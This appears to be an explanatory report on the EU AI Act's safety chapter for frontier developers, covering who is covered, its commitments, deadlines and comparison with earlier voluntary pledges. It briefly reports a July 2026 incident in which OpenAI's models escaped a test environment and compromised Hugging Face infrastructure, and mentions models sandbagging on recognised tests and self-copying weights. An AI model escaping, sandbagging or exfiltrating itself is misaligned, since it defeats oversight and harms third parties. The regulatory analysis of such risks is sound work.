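The table groups the models on Epoch AI's list by developer. It shows which developers had probably crossed the threshold by mid-2025 and gives the highest numerical estimate for any of each developer's models. The last column comes from the European Commission's list of signatories as of September 2026.

| Developer | Based in | Models above 10^25 | Highest estimate (operations) | Code of practice |
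|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Signed in full |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Signed in full |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Safety chapter only |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Not signed |
| Inflection AI | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Not signed |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Not signed |
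| Mistral AI | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Signed in full |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Not signed |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Not signed |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Not signed |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Not signed |

Seven of the 12 companies are American, and they made 26 of the 33 models. The American majority is small when counted by company, which is the fairer measure of whom the rules bind. Two more developers from other countries would have reduced the American share of companies to half.

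It is unclear whether the three Chinese developers and Aramco offer these models in the EU. If they don't, seven of the remaining eight companies are American, and the other is Mistral. Amazon and Microsoft, which are not on Epoch AI's list, may also have crossed the threshold since mid-2025. Adding them to all 12 would make nine of 14 companies American. On any of these counts, most of the covered developers were American in mid-2025.

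The number of covered firms and where they are based are less certain for late 2026. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B needed only about a quarter more compute to reach the threshold, and Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute behind frontier models. Alibaba has very probably passed the threshold since, and other Chinese developers may have too. They are covered only if they place those models on the EU market. Releasing a model there for free counts, so a company can be covered without any paying customers in Europe.

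### Why the signatories are a poor guide

Eight of the 21 companies that signed the whole code are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. Counting xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, nine of 22 are American. At least nine signatories are European, including Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn and Fastweb from Italy, and Mistral, Pleias and LINAGORA from France. Cohere is Canadian and Bria AI is Israeli. Anyone testing the claim against the list of signatories would conclude that most of the companies are not American.

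But the signatories and the companies with very large models are largely different groups. Only five of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list accepted the safety chapter: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Many of the other signatories are small companies with no model near 10^25 operations, so the chapters relevant to them are those on transparency and copyright.

Counting only signatories would leave out some of the world's largest developers. Meta publicly refused to sign the Code of Practice, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and no Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list of signatories. If these companies have systemic-risk models on the EU market, they have the same Article 55 duties as OpenAI.

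### Whether the group has outgrown 15

The 12 companies counted in mid-2025 were within the range of 5 to 15 that the chairs of the safety chapter had assumed, and some of the 12 may not offer their models in the EU. But the number of models above the threshold has probably more than doubled since then, and the Commission has not changed the threshold.

The number of companies need not have grown as fast as the number of models. On Epoch AI's list, each developer had nearly three models on average. At the same ratio, the 77 models that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026 would come from about 28 companies. That is probably too high, because the leading developers release new models every year and so account for much of the growth. A worldwide total between 12 and 28 is plausible, and fewer companies would have such models on the EU market.

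The first enforcement steps hint that the number is near the top of that range or above it. In August 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information about systemic risk to more than 30 providers, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The Commission did not publish a full list of recipients, and a company can receive such a request without having a systemic-risk model. If more than half of the recipients have one on the EU market, the number of firms covered already exceeds the chairs' upper figure.

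## What the safety chapter requires, step by step

Article 55 lists the safety duties in four points. The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, expands them into ten commitments with 32 measures. Its four appendices cover risks, comparisons between models, testing and security. A developer that signs must write a safety framework while training a model, test the model and decide whether to release it, report to the AI Office at launch, and watch for problems afterwards.

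### The safety framework

Measure 1.1 requires the developer's framework to define levels of risk, called tiers, and describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would need. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer must state its assumptions.

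For its other processes, the developer needs to provide only a "high-level description", which could mean a few pages or a long manual. In a sample framework, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, interpreted the phrase as covering everything in Commitments 2 to 6, from identifying risks to securing the model.

The developer must confirm the framework, which means getting the necessary internal approvals, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model or two weeks before launch, whichever comes first. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy (Measure 1.4).

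Under Measure 1.2, the developer runs quick tests during training at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of compute. It must complete a full risk assessment before launch. Measure 1.3 requires a review of the framework every 12 months from launch, or sooner if something has seriously undermined the framework, such as an incident showing that a model's risks are probably unacceptable. In the review, the developer must record and explain any times it did not follow the framework. It must send the AI Office any updated framework, but the chapter does not require it to send the review.

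### Which risks a developer must assess

Commitment 2 concerns identifying risks. Every signatory must assess four of them, whatever it thinks of its own model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
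- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Measure 2.1 also requires a search for other systemic risks. The developer must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples in Appendix 1 include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and risks to animal welfare. A listed risk counts only if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. The developer applies that definition itself and may conclude that no risk beyond the four named ones meets it, but it must describe its search to the AI Office.

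For each risk it identifies, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm could come about (Measure 2.2).

### Testing the model

Commitment 3 requires the developer to analyse every risk it has identified. The developer first gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as scientific literature, past incidents and interviews with experts (Measure 3.1). It then tests the model (Measure 3.2). Possible methods include question sets, adversarial testing and "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers can find unexpected behaviour.

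Appendix 3 sets the standard for these tests. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results, and the results must give some indication of how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly because it has recognised a test. If customers will use the model with other software and tools, the developer must test it that way. The European Commission lists this requirement among the parts of the chapter that apply to AI agents, which act on their surroundings as well as answering questions.

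Under the appendix, testers also need enough computing power, engineering support and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A doctorate or three years' work in the field would indicate that a tester is qualified. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. A developer could use a shorter period, such as a few days, but would have to explain why it was enough.

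The developer next models how each risk could turn into harm (Measure 3.3) and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" instead of a number, provided that the method behind it is state of the art.

### Independent external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified external evaluators, with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, to assess each of the model's systemic risks. There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or on the market. The second is for a developer that looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone suitable. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

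The second exception could become a loophole if developers set unreasonably high standards for evaluators, or if there are too few evaluators. The criteria for qualification and independence therefore matter. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office used a workshop in July 2026 to propose a way of scoring evaluators on both. Experts from 19 organisations attended, and some asked for clearer rules on financial and management independence. The AI Office published its replies in October but said they were its current views and may change.

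External access continues after launch. Measure 3.5 requires the developer to monitor how people use the model and what it can do, and to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access. The access must cover the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning that either version produces. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This duty does not apply to "similarly safe or safer" models.

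### Deciding whether to go ahead

The developer must then decide whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4). Measure 4.1 requires it to divide each of the four named risks into tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, one tier might begin where a model gives a novice substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can currently do. If tiers don't suit another systemic risk, the developer may use different criteria for it.

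The firm must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps those risks acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after the assessment, and users can get around safeguards. The chapter does not say how large the margin should be.

Measure 4.2 contains the strictest rule in the chapter. A developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must keep the model off the market, restrict access to it or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going any further. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so a developer cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

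The decision remains the developer's own. Nothing in the chapter makes it wait for the AI Office to approve a launch.

### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5 has a single measure: the developer must use safeguards that are appropriate and robust against attempts to defeat them. The chapter lists optional examples, such as filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it to vetted users first.

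Commitment 6, on security, is much more specific. The developer sets a "Security Goal" stating which attackers it will protect the model against (Measure 6.1). It must plan for at least the outside attacker described in the glossary, a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the developer's organisation. The developer must also guard against insiders, including its managers, its researchers and the AI model itself.

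Campos described this as protection against everyone except states. The chapter does not always require protection against states, but the goal must cover "other expected threat actors" and account for the model's present and future abilities. A developer whose model would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service may therefore find it hard to leave states out.

Appendix 4 lists the defences for meeting the goal (Measure 6.2). They include a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, encryption, background checks on staff with access, and isolated environments for running the model. A developer can replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same objective, and can introduce the defences in stages as the model becomes more capable.

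A model is exempt from these security measures if it is less capable than some model whose parameters anyone can download, since thieves would gain little from stealing it. As the best downloadable models improve, this exemption will cover more of the developers behind the frontier.

### The Model Report

By the day of the launch, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7). It contains:

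- a description of the model, how the developer trained it and how it should behave (Measure 7.1);
- the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would fail (Measure 7.2);
- the results of the risk assessment, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a description of all safeguards (Measure 7.3);
- any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, subject to confidentiality (Measure 7.4);
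- information on wider changes in risk, such as a new training technique that makes powerful models cheaper (Measure 7.5).

Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to outline how it intends to improve the model over the next six months. The outline gives the AI Office some warning of future capabilities, including any gains the developer expects from using AI to build AI.

Measure 7.7 allows redactions only where national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still provide, without delay, an interim report containing its reasons for proceeding and any information on wider changes in risk.

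The developer must update the report whenever its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold (Measure 7.6). If the cause is a planned change to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

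### How much one commitment can demand

Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for managing the risks. The European Commission tells companies that the AI Act does not require "any particular internal governance", although developers of high-risk systems need an accountability framework. The safety chapter goes much further. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate.

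The measure describes an arrangement that a developer can adopt if it wants the AI Office to presume that it complies:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
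| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit team or its equivalent |

Dividing these duties between executives is probably the hardest part for a young company. The head of research can be responsible for managing the risks but can't also monitor how well the company manages them.

Few developers seem to have had such an arrangement in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on risk governance. The median was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Eight developers scored zero for having an executive risk officer, seven scored zero for internal audit, and none had a central team coordinating all of its AI risk management. The scores could understate what existed, because a company may have roles that its framework doesn't mention, but many developers would probably have to create new posts.

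*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a paper written to inform guidance on Commitment 8, points out that internal audit is standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, and that a company can outsource some or all of the work. The requirement is therefore familiar to large businesses, though unusual for AI developers, and the biggest covered developers may be able to extend audit teams they already have.

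In October 2026 the European Commission published a separate report on this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The report analyses the measure's wording, its purpose and its place among related laws, along with general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives a set of priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

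Measure 8.1 is short, but a company may need lawyers, new staff and a reorganised management to follow it. Measure 8.2 also requires the company's management bodies to make sure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture", signs of which include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

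### Incidents and records

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Measure 9.1 requires a developer to search sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases for evidence that its model has caused harm, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems.

Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the first report according to the kind of harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
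| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. A reasonable suspicion that the model directly or indirectly led to the harm is enough, even without proof.

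The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response (Measure 9.2). The root cause analysis can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template that follows Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

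An incident can be reportable even if no customer was using the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Act required a report in this case but might not require one in future cases.

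Commitment 10 requires the developer to keep detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after launch, and to show them to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1). The developer must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment. It must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years (Measure 9.4). Measure 10.2 requires it to publish summaries of the framework and Model Report, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

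### A dated example

Suppose that a large developer notifies the Commission of a new model, its most capable, on 1 March 2027 and launches it on 1 June. No exemption applies. On Saturday 10 July, the developer learns that the model contributed to a serious disruption of a country's power grid. For the table, also suppose that the damage is irreversible and the developer resolves the incident on 31 August.

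| Latest date | What the developer must do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2027 | Confirm its safety framework | 1.1 |
| 5 April 2027 | Give the AI Office the framework, if it confirmed it on 29 March | 1.4 |
| Before 1 June 2027 | Complete the full risk assessment and find the risks acceptable | 1.2, 4.2 |
| 1 June 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report | 7.7 |
| 22 June 2027 | Deliver the full Model Report, if it qualified for the 15-day extension | 7.7 |
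| 12 July 2027 | Send the first incident report | 9.3 |
| 9 August 2027 | Send an update on the incident, four weeks after a first report on 12 July | 9.3 |
| 30 October 2027 | Send the final incident report | 9.3 |
| 1 December 2027 | Update the Model Report, unless the incident requires this sooner | 7.6 |
| 1 June 2028 | Complete the yearly review of the framework, unless the incident requires this sooner | 1.3 |
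| 1 June 2037 | Keep the model's documentation until at least this date | 10.1 |

Under the limit of two weeks before launch alone, the developer could confirm its framework as late as 18 May, but the four-week limit expires first. If the developer runs a public call for external evaluators for 20 business days and then gives them another 20 to work, it has to open the call in early April.

The incident deadline includes the weekend because it is set in days under Measure 9.3, while other measures use business days. The developer therefore has only Sunday and Monday to prepare its first report. In 2032, five years after the incident, it can begin to discard the records, oldest first.

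The two-day limit applies only if a serious disruption is also irreversible, which it may not be if engineers restore the power within hours. The deadline would then depend on what other harm occurred: 15 July for a serious cybersecurity breach, 20 July if someone died, and 25 July for serious harm to health or property. If there was no such harm, the developer might not have to report at all.

The developer may not know by 12 July whether the disruption is irreversible. Measure 9.3 requires it to report a suspected link between its model and the disruption, but does not say what to do if it is unsure whether the disruption is irreversible. The term "irreversible" comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many terms in that definition are vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised the resulting confusion. A cautious developer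 would report within two days anyway, since the chapter states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What makes the duties light

The biggest reason to call the duties light is that developers set their own risk tiers. The chapter requires measurable tiers and a written justification, but it sets no limit on the acceptable probability of a disaster. Two developers could test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions about whether to launch, and both comply with Measure 4.1.

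Developers also have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Their methods and baselines differ, which makes their results hard to compare. They also pay less consistent attention to releases for selected users, who may get a less restricted version of the model. Some of GovAI's nine recommendations would need new guidance or a revised code.

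Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argued more broadly that the AI Office is enforcing rules against criteria that developers partly define themselves, and that developers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. The first point is largely right. The second is too strong for signatories, because Measure 7.2 requires them to explain how they decided to proceed and Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions for the AI Office. But they only have to hand over those records when the AI Office asks, so its staff need to know what to ask for.

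Many of the chapter's requirements also depend on the word "appropriate", which applies to risk tiers, safety margins, safeguards, monitoring and resources. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That leaves much to judgement, and a developer with good lawyers could defend quite a wide range of choices.

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models reduces the work in a more predictable way. The developer compares the new model with a reference model, which must have completed the full process or been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The new model qualifies if it brings no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, which usually means having built it.

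The exemption spares a developer outside evaluations, the free access for evaluators, the six-monthly updates and the public summary. The developer still needs the framework, internal tests and the first Model Report. The exemption is useful for a cheaper version of an existing product but offers little relief for frontier models, since each is supposed to be more capable than the last. Its main weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the chapter's assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

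Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, get simpler rules. They can put less detail in the Model Report, assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluators. They must still assess the four named risks and stop if the risks are unacceptable. Training such large models is expensive, so few companies covered by the rules are likely to be small enough to benefit.

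The limited duty to publish makes compliance easier for every signatory. A developer can keep its summaries private if it judges that publication isn't necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive details from those it publishes. Outside researchers and journalists may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer's risk tiers are reasonable.

### What makes the duties heavy

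The standard developers must meet rises over time. The chapter requires "state-of-the-art" frameworks, tests, risk models and methods of estimating risk. Under the glossary, this goes beyond "best practice", which is what covered developers accept as the best available, and includes the forefront of relevant research. If a university or a competitor develops a clearly better test for cyber capabilities, signatories may have to adopt it or something equally good, even if most of them were content with the old one.

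The word "appropriate" gives developers less freedom than it seems to. In the chapter's preamble, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer could not safely defend a weak test by pointing out that other companies use it.

The AI Office also sees far more than the public does. It receives the complete framework and Model Report, including test samples, descriptions of security measures and plans for the next six months. Developers may not withhold any of this to protect commercial secrets, although EU law requires the AI Office to keep it confidential. A developer that sets generous risk tiers therefore has to defend them to a regulator that can read the underlying results and compare them with other developers' results.

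How much pressure this creates depends on the regulator's staff. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that its experts had little time to follow frontier AI developments. Even unredacted reports would do little to restrain a developer if the office had too few people to read them.

The chapter is most demanding where it leaves the least to judgement. A developer has to assess all four named risks, look for outside evaluators unless its model is exempt, send its reports on time and stop if it finds the risks unacceptable. It has much more freedom to decide what counts as acceptable. For a company that already tests its models carefully, the extra work is mostly documenting, giving outsiders access and reorganising management. A company that does little testing would have to build most of the process from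 scratch.

The AI Office can narrow developers' remaining discretion without amending the code, because signatories accept in the chapter's preamble that they must interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance. The Commission's October 2026 publications on external evaluators and Commitment 8 both concern terms that the code had left open. If similar guidance follows on risk tiers and safety margins, developers will lose some of the discretion that now makes their duties lighter.

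## The code compared with the Seoul and White House promises

Companies that had signed the White House commitments of 2023 or the Seoul commitments of 2024 would have recognised much of the safety chapter. Comparing the texts shows which of the chapter's duties repeat a promise and which go further, but not whether companies kept their promises.

### What companies promised the White House

The official text of the eight commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each company promised to:

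1. test its models by red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing, using both its own staff and outsiders;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, meaning a model's parameters, from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell when sound or images are AI-generated;
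6. publish a report on the abilities, limits and risks of each significant new model;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first commitment is the most detailed. Companies promised to red-team every major public release within scope, with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, models' use of tools, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as discrimination. Under the third, which is also fairly concrete, they promised to give access to unreleased weights only to staff who needed it for their jobs, and to run a programme to detect insider threats.

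The White House commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments covered no model on sale when the companies signed.

It is also unclear whether the frontier in this definition is fixed or changes over time. If "current" means July 2023, almost every large model released since then is probably in scope. If it means the day of each release, a company has promised nothing about a model that is slightly behind the leader at launch. The AI Act avoids this gap because its compute threshold also covers models behind the frontier.

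The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. This helps defenders of the EU rules, because companies that signed can hardly claim to be surprised that such promises became law. But the document referred to plans for American legislation and an international code of conduct, and did not mention the EU.

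### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments focus less on particular tests than on the thresholds a company uses to decide whether a risk is too high. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces their eight paragraphs in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life (paragraph I). It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from trusted outsiders (II), and explain how its safeguards would keep risks below them (III). It would also say what it would do if a model reached a threshold (IV). If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

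In the remaining paragraphs, companies promised to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (VI). They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, to share more sensitive details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments (VII), and to explain what part outsiders play in the process, if any (VIII). Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

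The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Article 3 of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in almost the same words, so the Seoul commitments and the Act are meant to cover nearly the same models.

The introduction to the Seoul commitments also repeats all eight White House items in shortened form, as "current best practices" that the signatories affirm. A company that signed only in Seoul therefore accepted a short version of the White House list, even for models that only match the frontier.

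### Thirteen duties compared

The table compares 13 duties from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* with the two earlier texts. A duty counts as new if a company could have ignored its subject entirely without breaking either set of promises. It counts as loosely promised if a company had to do something about it but could have done much less than the code requires. Arabic numerals refer to the White House commitments and Roman numerals to the Seoul paragraphs.

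| Group | Duty in the code | Closest earlier promise |
|---|---|---|
| Promised in similar terms | Red-team the model before release | White House 1, repeated in Seoul |
| Promised in similar terms | Assess risks throughout the model's life | Seoul I |
| Promised in similar terms | Adopt a safety framework with measurable risk limits | Seoul II and III, plus a promise to publish the framework |
| Promised in similar terms | Halt if the risks are not acceptable | Seoul IV |
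| Promised loosely | Have independent external evaluators test for each systemic risk | White House 1; Seoul I, "as appropriate" |
| Promised loosely | Protect model weights against a defined level of attack | White House 3; Seoul III |
| Promised loosely | Assign responsibility for risk from the board downwards | Seoul VI |
| Promised loosely | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework and Model Report | Seoul VII |
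| New | Assess the risk of harmful manipulation | None |
| New | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | None; White House 2 concerns general information-sharing |
| New | Give outside researchers free access to less-guarded versions of the model | None; White House 4 concerns rewards for finding flaws |
| New | Protect staff who report risks | None |
| New | Keep technical records for ten years | None |

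Only four of the 13 duties repeat a promise at about the same strength. The exact count means little, because dividing the chapter more finely would change it. But the duties would mainly repeat existing promises only if a large majority of them belonged in this group.

The four repeated duties are nevertheless the core of the chapter. A company assesses a model, compares the result with limits it has set in advance, and stops if the model exceeds them. Article 55 mentions neither frameworks nor limits. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a comparison on LessWrong, notes that the AI Act does not strictly require a safety framework, and that the code adds one as a way to carry out the Act's duties on evaluation and risk assessment. The drafters very probably took this structure from the Seoul promises.

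One minor requirement follows the Seoul text especially closely. In Seoul, companies promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. Measure 1.1 requires a developer to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead, but neither text requires a company to involve them.

The main reason to call the code's duties light is that companies set their own thresholds, as they already could under the Seoul promises. The code adds detail to the duty to halt, but a company that had taken its Seoul promise literally would already have accepted the principle.

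### The hardest cases

Outside testing arguably belongs in the first group. White House signatories promised external red-teaming for all major releases within scope, drawing on "independent domain experts", which is close to a firm duty. But they did not define independence or promise testers any particular access or amount of time. In Seoul they promised only to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate".

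A company could have kept both promises by hiring a consultancy for a few days, even one that depended on the company for most of its income. That would not satisfy the code, which rules out financial dependence and requires adequate time and access. The developer must also explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report. The code makes an exception for developers that find nobody suitable, so the difference could be smaller in practice than the wording suggests.

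The duty to give a regulator unredacted reports falls between the second group, loosely promised, and the third, new. It is in the second because Seoul signatories promised to share details that they could not publish. But they could choose which details to share and with whom. The Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, so OpenAI could keep its promise by briefing Washington, and Mistral by briefing Paris. No company had promised to send anything to the AI Office, let alone a complete report by the day of launch, so the duty could reasonably be placed in the third group instead.

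The code applies an existing method of assessment to a new subject, harmful manipulation. The White House list covers "misuse" and "societal risks", either of which could be read generously to include manipulation. Its promise to label AI-generated sound and images also addresses one way of deceiving people. But neither the White House nor the Seoul text names manipulation as something to test for, and in Seoul each company decided which severe risks to cover. A company could therefore leave manipulation out and still say it had kept its promises.

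The duty to protect staff who report risks is new, but it is fairly soft because the code lists the absence of retaliation only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter thought existing legal protection for such staff was limited. They recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated reporting channel that gives staff the same rights as whistleblowers who report to national authorities.

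### Promises the code leaves out

The code gives the regulator more information than the companies had promised, but it requires them to publish less. White House signatories said they would publish a report on every significant new model within scope, including the safety tests they had run and the model's effects on fairness and bias. Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks. The code requires developers to publish summaries at most.

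The safety chapter also has no general duty to do research on societal risks or to build AI for medicine and climate policy. It mentions rewards for people who find flaws twice, as an example of how to monitor a model after launch and as a security measure to use "as appropriate". Some of these omissions are reasonable, because the chapter concerns systemic risk, which has little to do with a promise to help fight cancer.

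These gaps could matter if companies treat the EU rules as a replacement for their White House promises, which were to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The text of the promises does not specify whose regulations count, so a company that wanted to publish less could argue that the AI Act had ended its promise. The rest of the document, however, suggests that the parties had American rules in mind.

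### Which developers had promised nothing

A duty can repeat an earlier promise only for companies that made that promise. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from an American privacy organisation, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the seven companies that signed at the White House in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed that September.

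The Seoul list was more international. The first 16 companies, as AGORA lists them, were:

- from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- from elsewhere: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China).

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. That brought the total to 20.

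The next table applies these lists to the 12 developers that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 as having models above 10^25 operations.

| Developers | White House, 2023 | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection AI, Nvidia | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI | No | Yes |
| ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco | No | No |

Nine of the 12 had therefore made the Seoul promises before the code came out. The other three may not offer their large models in the EU. Amazon and Microsoft, which may have crossed the threshold since, signed both sets of promises. So for the companies most likely to be covered in 2025, the defenders were right that nearly all had made promises of this kind.

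The overlap was weaker for the White House commitments. Mistral, the only EU company among the 12, never signed them and accepted their content only through the short list in the Seoul text. The overlap will also shrink if newcomers cross the compute threshold. Alibaba, which has very probably crossed it, signed neither set of commitments, so every safety duty in the code would be new to it.

### When a promise becomes law

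The duty to halt is worded much the same in the Seoul commitments and the code, but a company that ignores it faces different consequences. Under the commitments, each company reported on itself, and nobody could demand its documents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and it can also impose fines.

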